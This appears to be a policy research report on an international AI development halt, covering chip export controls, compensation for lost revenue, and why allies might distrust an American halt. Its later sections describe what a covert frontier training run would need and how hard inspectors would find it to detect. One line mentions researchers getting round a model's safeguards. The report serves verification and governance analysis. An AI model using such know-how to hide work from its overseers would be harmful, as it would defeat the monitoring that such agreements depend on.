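In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the rule to chipmaking equipment but exempted Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel got no exemption. The exemption rewarded governments that had adopted their own controls, or that Washington trusted to do so, and gave them a benefit they could lose. A month later the Dutch announced that they would also control some measuring and inspection equipment.

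South Korea has had a different kind of exception. Samsung and SK hynix make memory chips in the Chinese cities of Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian, and the 2022 rules would have cut those plants off from American tools. The United States exempted the firms for a year, made the exemption open-ended in 2023, and announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw it. At the end of that year it allowed tool shipments for 2026 under annual approvals. Yearly renewal helped to shrink the exemptions for methyl bromide under the Montreal Protocol, but the South Korean firms have to ask a single government, which can refuse for reasons unrelated to chips.

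### The MATCH Act

A U.S. bill introduced in April 2026 would set allies a deadline for closing gaps in their chip export controls. The Senate version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), and the House version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), differed in how long they would give allies.

| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House committee text, April 2026 |
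|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match American rules | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | One, of up to 90 days | One, of up to 60 days |
| When Washington would act instead | If diplomacy had failed and more delay would materially harm American security | If officials could not certify that every supplier country had matched |
| Servicing machines in listed Chinese factories | Licence needed, with a policy of refusal | Licence needed, with refusal presumed |
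| If an ally later matched the rules | Washington could lift its own controls | Washington could lift its own controls |

Both texts would extend American authority to foreign machines that contain any American content, or a chip presumably designed or made using American technology. Few modern machines would fall outside that definition. Washington could also restrict what foreign companies do with essential American components.

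The House text would forbid officials to use the extension in a way that harmed American companies' technological lead over allied ones. American toolmakers have complained since 2022 that they bear more of the cost while allies free-ride, and this clause would protect them from bearing it for longer. The Dutch, however, believe a foreign legislature is writing their trade policy.

The Senate bill was more generous in places. It described a diplomatic agreement, reached partly through "positive incentives", as the best path to alignment, but did not specify or fund those incentives. It also exempted existing plants in China from the countrywide bans if their owners were headquartered elsewhere, which would protect Samsung and SK hynix.

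By June, Dutch ministers had made two trips to Washington within a short time over a US bill to restrict ASML's sales to China (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*). In November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that his government was trying to stop the bill from passing (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*).

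Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), an account of Politico's reporting by the Chinese state agency Xinhua. Germany also has a commercial interest, because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Nicolas Forissier, who represented France at the meeting, promised that the EU would "have a response" if the law hurt its companies, according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*.

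Congress went ahead with the act in early December, when Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve adding it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the negotiators had made one concession to toolmakers, who would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. The act was not yet law, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

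The House text leaves less discretion than Sjoerdsma implied by saying that putting the act into effect would be the administration's choice. Under the text, the commerce secretary "shall" impose the controls if an ally has not matched them, and the extension cannot be used to accept weaker ones. Reagan could drop his pipeline sanctions once they had become too damaging, but under a law of this kind Trump could drop the controls only if officials certified that the allies had complied or Congress changed the law.

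The Dutch could still comply on paper and grant licences generously. The House text would therefore require Washington to restore its own controls within 60 days of finding that an ally has weakened the rules, including through the way it grants licences. American officials would in effect be reviewing Dutch licensing decisions. Complying with any such law would also expose ASML to legal risk in China, which this year adopted decrees with heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

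### Who gained the Chinese sales?

China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times. ASML said at the time that it was filling old Chinese orders while other customers were buying less. Fear of further restrictions probably also increased sales. By one estimate, China's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to 340 or more, so most arrived after the Dutch rules took effect.

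China accounted for 29.1 per cent of ASML's total sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20 per cent this year. Because total sales are growing fast, sales to China would fall only from about €9.5 billion to about €9 billion. So far the controls have changed which machines ASML sells to China more than how much it earns there.

A deadline could set off another rush of purchases. If Chinese companies kept buying DUV machines at the recent rate of about $0.5 billion a month, they would spend another $4 billion during the 240 days that the House text gives allies. They would presumably buy faster, and ASML would have good reason to sell them whatever was still legal. Both bills would require officials to report how they were preventing stockpiling before they could grant an extension, but only Dutch officials could stop ASML from shipping before the American controls began.

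Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials in tools that deposit or etch layers of material, so their sales in China help test whether allied companies took business from American ones. ASML's figures can't show this because no American company makes comparable lithography machines. According to the companies' quarterly results, China provided about half of Tokyo Electron's sales in the spring of 2024 and about 45 per cent of Applied Materials' sales early that year. Both shares were unusually high, whereas Applied Materials' share should have fallen if Tokyo Electron had been taking its Chinese customers on a large scale. Hindustan Times reports that in 2026 both companies still depend on China more than ASML does.

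The figures give little support to the idea that Japan profited greatly from moving more slowly, but they are rough evidence. Applied Materials might have sold even more without the American rules, and China's share of a company's revenue doesn't measure that company's share of the Chinese market. A proper test would compare sales of the same type of tool to the same factories before and after each rule.

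Chinese toolmakers have gained more clearly. Bernstein estimates that their share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter this year. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the MATCH Act would speed this up. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, counters that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push the company out anyway. If Moolenaar is right, ASML would eventually lose those sales even without the act, and the Dutch loss would be smaller than it looks. But the Chinese share rose during both American controls and a Chinese campaign for self-sufficiency, so the increase does not show which matters more.

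### Selling chips while blocking machines

Washington has meanwhile changed its policy on US companies' chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weakened AI chip, but by the summer it had allowed those sales again. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if a quarter of the proceeds went to the US government.

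The Dutch politician Bart Groothuis complained that blocking European machines while some American companies sold AI chips to China "doesn't make any sense", according to Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). Dutch ministers have mostly argued instead that each country decides its own security and export policy.

There is a case for restricting lithography machines more tightly than H200s, because a machine can print chips for many years while an H200 goes out of date, and Chinese firms that buy American chips have less reason to buy Huawei's. But a finished chip adds to China's computing power immediately, unlike a lithography machine. The difference in treatment is also hard to defend to Dutch voters, since Washington would take 25% of what Nvidia earned from the H200, while ASML gave up its sales without compensation.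 Europeans made much the same complaint in 1982, when the United States kept selling grain to the Soviet Union.

Nvidia gained little from the H200 concession. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in November that there had been few Chinese orders, according to Reuters, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the chip to China. Another measure in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of the next generation, Blackwell, for at least 18 months. American policy is moving back towards what the allies were told to expect in 2022, but four years of reversals have given them a reason to wait before making sacrifices of their own.

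### Did pressure or conviction bring the allies along?

The record so far suggests that allies align with US controls late, partially and under threat, though their governments describe it differently. In March 2023 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that the new controls were meant to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoid long-term strategic dependence and preserve Dutch technological leadership. Japan's trade ministry said it wanted to prevent military use of its technology and was not targeting any particular country.

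These reasons are believable. Both countries have advanced industries to protect, and Japan is a neighbour of China. The Dutch did not loosen their rules when Washington let Nvidia sell the H200, although that gave them an excuse to. Šefčovič attacked the MATCH Act but said that Brussels also wanted to stop the misuse of advanced technology, and offered closer coordination "on an equal footing".

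Security concerns explain the timing less well than American pressure does. China's military ambitions were well known before October 2022, but neither government controlled these tools until the United States had done so and asked them to follow. The Dutch also added the two older ASML machines to their list only after Washington had begun requiring export licenses for them. Most likely, both governments accepted the general security argument, but American pressure determined when they acted and how far they went.

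Europe may also rank its dangers differently from Washington. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank quoted by Freedom Bunker, argues that Europe's main security problem is Russia, and that Europeans suspect Washington of being too accommodating towards Moscow. A Dutch minister who agrees might see China as a risk without thinking that countering it is worth €9 billion a year. In a halt coalition, an ally could similarly take the danger from advanced AI seriously but rank it below the danger from Russia, and then ask for American help against Russia before agreeing to a lower ceiling.

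US threats succeeded in restricting exports of chipmaking tools partly because ASML needs American components and its bus-sized machines have to pass through customs. The US would have far less power over how hard French officials looked for a secret training run in France.

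## Who would pay for the lost revenue?

Under present plans, each country would bear its own losses. No published proposal for an AI halt appears to include payments between governments for lost revenue, and no ally has paid ASML for the sales to China it gave up. Governments have compensated one another for the costs of a common policy before, notably in the Gulf crisis of 1990–91 and under the Montreal Protocol. The description below of how compensation would work in a halt coalition is inference, and the worked examples use invented numbers.

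### What the published plans offer

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would compensate people who own AI chips, but not countries that make them. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy the chips, or offer owners benefits, such as cheap electricity, for keeping them in monitored facilities. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price to prevent anyone from repairing them for secret use. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but their draft has no fund to cover them.

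A post by MIRI's technical governance team proposes helping members in kind by letting them use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work. Richer members would also share costs with poorer ones. The coalition would pay former AI developers to do safer research, partly to make it more expensive for a rogue state to hire them. That would be cheap. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so paying each of them $500,000 a year would cost $2.5 billion annually.

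*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes two more incentives: a joint research laboratory and a scheme to share AI resources with countries far from the frontier. These mostly suit countries that have little AI, and would not make up for orders lost by a chipmaker such as SK hynix.

### Which losses could anyone measure?

Lost sales of chips and chipmaking tools are the easiest losses to measure, because companies have signed contracts and published accounts. But claims along a supply chain overlap. Suppose an American designer sells a chip for 100, after paying 10 to a Taiwanese factory and 15 to a Korean memory maker. If that sale is lost, customers spend 100 less, but the three firms' lost revenue adds up to 125. Counting lost profit instead avoids this double counting and deducts the costs that firms no longer have to pay.

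The same deduction should apply to AI laboratories. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses illustrative numbers, not estimates, for a pause by the United States and China. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating, and 0.6 of that is saved development spending. A laboratory that sought compensation for a cancelled model's lost sales without subtracting the cost of training it would be claiming too much.

Lost income from cloud services and data centres is harder to estimate. An owner would lose the rent from tenants who train models, minus whatever it earned by running existing models instead, and nobody would know the net loss until some time after the halt began.

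Stranded investment is money already spent on plants or data centres that a halt makes useless. New chip plants can cost tens of billions of dollars, and Fortune (2025) noted that the advanced technology in AI processors has few other uses. Suppose a company builds a plant for $20 billion, expects it to last ten years, closes it after three and sells the equipment for $5 billion. The company has used $6 billion of the plant's value and recovered $5 billion, so its stranded investment is $9 billion. An auditor could check all these figures. But the coalition would need to exclude investments made after a cut-off date, or companies expecting compensation would keep building until the halt began.

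The largest claims would be for profits that firms expected to make in future, and these claims would have the weakest evidence. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), written by a private investor worried about AI shares, models a two-year pause starting in 2028. In the first year, AI revenue is $911 billion instead of $1.52 trillion, a loss of about $604 billion. The model values all the revenue lost up to 2040 at $112 trillion, 185 times as much. About a third of the undiscounted loss falls in 2040, ten years after the pause ends.

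The investor calls some of the assumptions "fairly arbitrary", and they affect the estimate more than the length of the pause does. Lengthening the pause from two years to four increases the immediate fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, only from 27.8 to 29.6 per cent. Much of the loss comes from assuming very fast growth without a pause and stricter regulation after one. A commenter on *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* objects that investors who leave AI put their money into something else, so a fall in AI shares is not the same as a loss to the economy.

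Firms would have good reason to exaggerate these future profits. They know more about their plans than any auditor, and a halt would prevent the events that could prove their forecasts wrong. They would also already have optimistic forecasts that they had used to raise money. A coalition that paid for both a stranded plant and the profits expected from it would pay twice, since the profits were the reason for building the plant.

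### How members could share a loss of 100

Suppose members A, B and C lose 60, 30 and 10 because of a halt. They agree to share the total in proportion to economic size. A and B each have 20 per cent of the combined economy, and C has 60 per cent.

| Member | Loss from the halt | Agreed share | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | Receives 40 |
| B | 30 | 20 | Receives 10 |
| C | 10 | 60 | Pays 50 |

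C might accept this if it valued the halt highly enough. Suppose the added safety is worth 30 each to A and B and 90 to C. Without payments, A would end up 30 worse off and refuse to join. If the halt then failed, C would get nothing. Under the formula, A and B would each gain 10 and C would gain 30. But C could gain nearly 50 by paying A slightly more than 30 and B almost nothing, so it would have reason to reject the formula and bargain with each member separately.

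The formula also rewards exaggeration. If A claims 90 instead of 60, the total rises to 130 and A's share of it to 26, so A receives 64 instead of 40. B then receives 4 instead of 10, and C pays 68 instead of 50. A keeps 80 per cent of every extra unit it claims, because the others bear 80 per cent of the total. The temptation would be strongest for a small economy with a big chip industry, such as Taiwan.

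### Would Washington pay or collect?

By the IMF's 2025 estimates, the United States accounts for roughly $30 trillion of the likely members' combined GDP of roughly $63 trillion. Under a formula based on economic size, it would therefore be a net payer if American companies suffered less than about half of the losses the coalition recognised, and a net recipient if they suffered more.

Who pays would depend on which losses count. American companies include the largest cloud providers, most of the leading AI laboratories and Nvidia, which designs most AI chips. In the following example, the United States and its allies are equal in size, so each side bears half.

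| What the coalition counts | American loss | Allied loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost profits on chips and tools | 100 | 150 | Washington pays 25 |
| The same, minus 60 that American cloud companies gain because chips are scarce | 40 | 150 | Washington pays 55 |
| Lost profits on chips and tools, plus 300 in future profits of American laboratories and cloud companies | 400 | 150 | Allies pay Washington 125 |

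The American claim could run to trillions of dollars. In Bayesian Investor's model, cloud companies have lost $5.2 trillion in market value one year into the pause, chip companies $4.0 trillion and frontier laboratories $1.9 trillion. If all those companies were American, Washington would pay nothing unless allied firms lost at least as much.

No Korean government could easily ask its taxpayers to compensate Microsoft. The most likely compromise is for each government to deal with its own laboratories and cloud companies, and for a common fund to cover only chips and tools. The US government would then pay, though probably only a modest amount.

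The US government might owe its own AI companies little compensation. Scher and colleagues point out that the Constitution requires compensation if the government seizes chips. A ban on certain uses of the chips might not require it. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court upheld a state ban on making alcohol, although the ban cut the value of one man's brewery from $10,000 to about $2,500 and he received no compensation. AI companies would surely sue, but they could lose.

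### What earlier schemes paid

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United Nations banned trade with Iraq. The embargo hurt Turkey, Jordan and Egypt, whose cooperation the United States needed. To raise money for these countries, Washington set up the Gulf Crisis Financial Coordination Group, which the US Treasury chaired and staffed. By 5 November donors had promised the three countries $10.4 billion, including $6.0 billion from Gulf states, according to Hansard (1990).

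Donors took longer to pay. In an early count, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that they had paid $6.7 billion of the $14.7 billion they had by then promised to countries hurt by the embargo. By October 1991 they had paid $10.6 billion of $16.2 billion, or 65 per cent, according to GAO's *Persian Gulf* (1991). Allies had also promised the United States about $54 billion towards its military costs, and had paid 94 per cent of it by mid-November. The United States therefore collected more than three times as much as the countries hurt by the embargo were promised. Its biggest contributors included Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which depended on American troops and so could not easily refuse.

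Claimants also set their own figures. MEES's *Four Countries Announce Official Estimates of Gulf Crisis Losses* (1990) reported that Egypt, Jordan, Turkey and Tunisia published estimates of their losses in September 1990, and that those of Egypt and Jordan were much higher than before. The two countries may have exaggerated, or the crisis may have become more expensive. The World Bank's *Gulf Crisis* noted that many other developing countries were also badly affected, although Egypt, Jordan and Turkey had received most of the attention.

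Politics affected who got help. GAO's *Jordan* describes how Jordan kept its distance from the allied war effort and continued to import Iraqi oil, and how the United States suspended military aid to it. In the House of Lords, Lord Kennet asked whether the group should move from the US Treasury to the United Nations, since the Treasury's "prime responsibility must be to the United States". The government replied that the move would serve no useful purpose (Hansard, 1991).

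Article 50 of the UN Charter gives a state with "special economic problems" caused by sanctions the right to consult the Security Council about a solution, but it provides no money. Twenty-one states used this right over the Iraq embargo. The Council's sanctions committee examined their cases and appealed to other governments to help them, but it could not make anyone pay. A halt treaty that offered only consultation would probably achieve as little.

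The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has worked much better. The ozone treaty's members agreed in 1990 that rich countries would pay into the fund according to a scale based on their UN dues. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined the treaty, and both did. For 2024–2026, donors agreed on $965 million. Donor and recipient countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, and decisions need a majority in both groups.

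The fund pays the extra cost of giving up a chemical, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. It generally doesn't replace all the profit a company hoped to make. It refused to pay for converting factories that companies had equipped to use ozone-damaging chemicals after 25 July 1995, which removed a reason to build more of them. But payments did not stop all cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

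The fund is also tiny compared with the chip industry. SK hynix's sales in one quarter of 2026 were about 80 times the fund's three-year budget.

Germany's coal phase-out is a better guide to paying for lost profits. Under a law passed in 2020, the government agreed to pay two power companies, RWE and LEAG, €4.35 billion for closing plants that burned lignite, a soft brown coal. The European Commission doubted that Germany should compensate them for profits so far in the future, and took until December 2023 to approve RWE's €2.6 billion. In 2024 the Commission and Germany reached an understanding that €1.2 billion of LEAG's share would cover fixed costs such as restoring mines, and that the company would get up to €550 million more only if its plants would otherwise have stayed profitable.

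Germany held auctions to close hard-coal power plants. Owners bid the payment they would accept to close, and in the first round the government closed 4.8 gigawatts for €317 million. Competition kept the payment to about €66,000 per megawatt, well below the €165,000 maximum the government had been prepared to pay. A halt coalition could use auctions to retire ordinary data centres, but not to compensate ASML, which would be the only bidder.

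### Cash or something else?

Cash can cover any kind of loss, but voters would notice a large cheque to a foreign chipmaker. Help in kind attracts less attention because its value is less certain. In the Gulf crisis the Pentagon received about $5.6 billion of equipment, transport and other support, and generally relied on the donors' own valuations, according to GAO. Donors can therefore overstate their contributions, as claimants can their losses.

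A purchase guarantee for permitted chips would suit Taiwan and Korea because it would keep their factories busy. For example, governments might guarantee sales of one million inference-only chips at $10,000 each. If customers bought only 700,000, governments would buy the other 300,000 for $3 billion. If customers bought them all, the guarantee would cost nothing. It would do little for ASML, whose sales depend on new factories. The chips would also have to be hard to use for training, or governments would be paying for the computing power that a cheat needs.

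Shared access to approved models would matter most to Europe. It would be cheap to provide, because an extra customer costs a model's owner only the computing power to serve them, but this also makes it doubtful as compensation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports a suggestion that sharing benefits could appeal to leading countries that want a larger share of the world market. If American companies gained customers that way, Europeans would reasonably refuse to count all of the access as payment.

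Washington could offer allies lower tariffs without asking Congress to spend money. Donald Trump once announced plans for a 100 per cent tariff on semiconductors, according to CSIS's *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout*. Dropping such a threat would look more like coercion than compensation. A country that had stopped exporting AI chips would also gain little from lower chip tariffs, so the offer would have to cover other goods. If an ally sold the United States $40 billion of cars a year, cutting the tariff by ten percentage points would be worth up to $4 billion a year, shared between its carmakers and American buyers.

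A president could quickly restore a tariff, so allies would value tariff relief less than cash. During the Gulf crisis, by contrast, the United States cancelled nearly $7 billion that Egypt owed it for weapons, and Egypt kept that benefit whatever happened later. But the coalition would lose its leverage over a member that had already received everything it was promised. Regular payments that stopped after a proven breach would give members a continuing reason to comply.

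### Are payments a bad idea?

Payments could reward countries for threatening to leave. If Korea received money after hesitating, the Netherlands, where ASML is based, would have reason to hesitate too. The coalition could respond by fixing the formula before anyone joined and paying only for audited losses. That would deter small members better than indispensable ones such as the Netherlands, which could demand a better formula.

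Payments could also tempt the payers to leave. In the earlier example of ten identical countries, four comply and each of them gains 0.5. An outsider gets 4 and would get only 1.5 by joining, so the members would have to pay it 2.5. They would still benefit, because a fifth country's restraint is worth 1 to each of them, or 4 in total, and each member's gain would rise from 0.5 to 0.875. But a payer that left while the other four still complied would get 4. Payments work better when members differ, as A, B and C do, and the halt would end if the payer left, which describes the United States better than Britain.

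Another objection is that compensation would protect whichever companies were dominant when the halt began. If the coalition based payments on SK hynix's 2026 profits, it would be replacing profits from a shortage that might have ended anyway. It could also pay for idle factories ready to restart production if the halt collapsed. The coalition could avoid some of this by compensating workers and regions first and paying companies only for equipment they dismantled, but shareholders would fight that.

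The most serious problem may be that Congress would have to approve the payments every year of a halt that could last decades. The Gulf donors were slow to pay even during a crisis with an obvious enemy. A halt that worked would produce no visible disaster, so a politician could easily ask why taxpayers were still sending money to Taiwan.

Governments can reduce this risk by raising the money from an industry instead. When Congress ended its system of tobacco quotas in 2004, it promised growers and quota owners about $10 billion over ten years and charged the cost to manufacturers and importers. A halt coalition could charge companies that sold access to permitted models, since the halt would protect them from newer competitors. A 5 per cent charge on $200 billion of sales would raise $10 billion a year. Most of those companies are American, so the United States would still be a payer, although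 its voters might not see the charge as foreign aid. A later Congress could still repeal the charge, and the companies would lobby it to do so.

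## Why might allies doubt that the United States had stopped?

Allies would doubt an American halt because the United States has most of the frontier laboratories and much of the world's compute, and foreigners cannot see into its classified programmes. Its record with allies would not reassure them either. The evidence for that record consists of documents from the 1940s and 1950s, the surveillance disclosures of 2013 and company statements from June 2026. The record's implications for a halt are inferred, and the estimates below of how long allies would have to catch a breach come from a theoretical model.

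### Why an American breach would be hard to rule out

Any member could try covert continuation, secretly carrying on frontier work it has agreed to stop. The United States could do this most easily without buying anything new. Going by Fithian's estimate of the chips used to train GPT-6 Astra and Zakaria's estimate of the American total, a secret run of that size would use less than 2 per cent of American compute, even if each of OpenAI's chips did the work of five H100s.

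If every other laboratory had stopped, a government that kept going for two years might gain a lead in hacking, weapons and business that nobody could close.

Secrecy rules would make it hard for allies to check that the United States had stopped. American agencies mark some documents "NOFORN", which bars all foreigners from seeing them, even British intelligence officers. A project under that marking in a government data centre would be closed to allied officials unless the halt agreement gave them access. MIRI's draft treaty might not give them access, because it allows lighter checks at sensitive sites.

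### What the United States promised Britain about the bomb

Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. Britain agreed to merge its atomic bomb project with the much larger American one. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass on information about it without the other's consent. The agreement also set up a joint committee in Washington to oversee the work.

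A year later, in September 1944, the two leaders initialled a short note at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, promising that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. Roosevelt died the following April. When British officials raised the note that summer, the Americans could not find their copy, and London had to send them a photocopy.

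Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act. It banned exchanges with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards. It also created a category of "restricted data" on weapons, with penalties up to death for the worst disclosures. The law made no exception for Britain. Most members of Congress did not know that the Quebec Agreement existed. When the congressional atomic energy committee learned of it in 1947, members were angry that Britain had a say over the use of American bombs. Britain gave up that right in January 1948.

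A small group of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. In 1958 Congress changed the law to let the United States share weapons information with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own weapons, which in practice meant Britain.

The McMahon Act was a public law, so it is evidence that the United States broke a promise, not that it worked in secret. In a halt, an ally likewise couldn't rely on a president's word if Congress had not approved it. The 1958 change set a worse precedent, because Britain regained US cooperation by building its own nuclear weapons. A government that remembered this might keep a small AI team working in secret in case Washington changed its mind, and its partners couldn't tell whether the team was a precaution or an attempt to get ahead.

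### What the 2013 disclosures showed

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists a large collection of its secret documents. That October the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that the agency had targeted Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone and that her number had been on its list since 2002. The White House replied that it "is not monitoring and will not monitor" her communications, but did not say whether it had done so before. In January 2014 Barack Obama promised not to monitor the leaders of close allies unless there was "a compelling national security purpose".

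Germany's federal prosecutor opened an investigation in 2014 into the alleged American tapping of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. He dropped it a year later because he could not prove the tapping in court. Germany is one of the most important American allies, and it had a published allegation, a leaked document and a public quarrel to work from. An ally that suspected a secret American training run would probably have much less to work from.

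The disclosures also suggest that members would not be able to monitor one another equally well. The United States could use its intelligence agencies to check whether France had stopped, but most allies lack comparable means of checking on the United States.

### Whom did the June 2026 suspension hit?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off foreigners' access.

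Accounts of what happened next differ. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* says in its summary that Washington forced Anthropic to block the models for non-US citizens, and Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) describes a cut-off of foreign access. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but the company switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

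| Date in 2026 | What happened | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both | General public | Trusted partners |
| 12 June | The government barred foreign nationals | None | None |
| 26 June | The government approved some American users | None | A set of American organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifted its controls | None until the next day | The same set |
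| 1 July | Anthropic restored access | General public | Restored, according to Anthropic |

The order therefore lasted 18 days and kept customers from Fable 5 for about 19 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds this down to two weeks, while Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, rounds it up to about three. According to Bove, more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos 5 back early. When the controls ended, Anthropic and the government were still discussing access for Anthropic's foreign partners.

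According to Anthropic, the government cited national security in its letter but gave no details. The company later said officials had seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. In one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. This account may well be accurate, but Anthropic wanted to put its product back on sale.

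Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. He kept the right to reimpose them, Sobhan reports. According to Fortune (2026), a Commerce Department spokesman said of the partial approval on 26 June that the department had worked to "ensure America remains the global leader in AI".

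### How allies reacted

European politicians mostly took the order as a warning about dependence. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country that relies on others for AI can be disconnected overnight, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. Al Carns, a British MP who had just resigned as armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting the model. The Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders wanted Fable 5 back and called on the Netherlands to develop its own models faster.

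Officials were more careful. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed out that the pause had affected customers in both countries, though he too raised the question of technological sovereignty.

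Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks the fears were overblown. In his view, the order was a hasty response to a suspected security hole, and export controls were the only tool the administration had. He adds that the administration could coerce allies, if it wanted to, without shutting down one of America's most valuable companies. But Reiners also reports that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration, asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models, and did not get it.

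The EU did get one informal assurance, that joining Pax Silica would not oblige it to copy American export controls on goods such as ASML's machines. The MATCH Act would press the Dutch to match those controls anyway. The act would not strictly break the assurance, which covered only the terms of membership, but European officials may not be reassured by that.

Reiners is probably right about the motive. The June order is evidence that Washington will act without consulting allies, separate users by nationality and restore Americans' access first. An ally could reasonably expect exceptions to a halt to follow the same pattern. The order is only weak evidence that Washington would hide AI work, because Anthropic made the order public within hours.

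The order also showed that allies cannot tell from a public shutdown whether nobody may run a model or Americans with permission still may. The order applied only to foreign nationals, so it did not stop Anthropic's American staff or federal agencies from using the models.

### What would a secret project need?

The number of chips needed depends on the project's purpose. Based on Scher and colleagues' figures for sixteen H100s, a thousand H100s could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. That would break the rules without producing anything better than models already in use. A government that wanted to move beyond GPT-6 Astra would need far more chips.

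| Need | Rough scale for a run like GPT-6 Astra's | What allies could see from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | More than 100,000 | Sales and shipments, but not what the chips are doing |
| Power | About 310 megawatts | Large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines |
| Staff | Probably several hundred | Departures, unexplained new jobs, leaks |
| Time | Four to six months, plus preparation | Little, until someone uses the model |

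The power figure is based on the ratio of chips to megawatts in Nvidia's latest Saudi deal. It is about a third of the 1 gigawatt planned for Stargate UAE, and a satellite could easily photograph a site of that size. But a halt would leave many such sites running legally for customers of existing models, so allies would need some form of inspection to find out what the chips inside were computing.

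A secret American project might be easier to detect from its staff than from its buildings. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin. During a halt, such silence would be a much weaker clue, because researchers would have a legitimate reason to stop publishing on frontier AI. Allies would instead have to notice that well-known researchers who had supposedly moved to medical AI, for example, had produced nothing.

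### How long would allies have to catch it?

The economist Li Gan tries to answer a version of this question in *Agreements Have a Clock*. He models two rivals, a leader and a follower, with a pause between the United States and China in mind. He does not model allies, and he describes his numbers as illustrative.

The follower starts six months behind the leader. Both countries freeze their best models for 36 months, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so research speed doubles every year. If the follower cheats from the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen model. If it starts a year into the pause, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The time to react to cheating therefore falls by more than half over two years, even though the gap between the two countries' models looks the same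 throughout.

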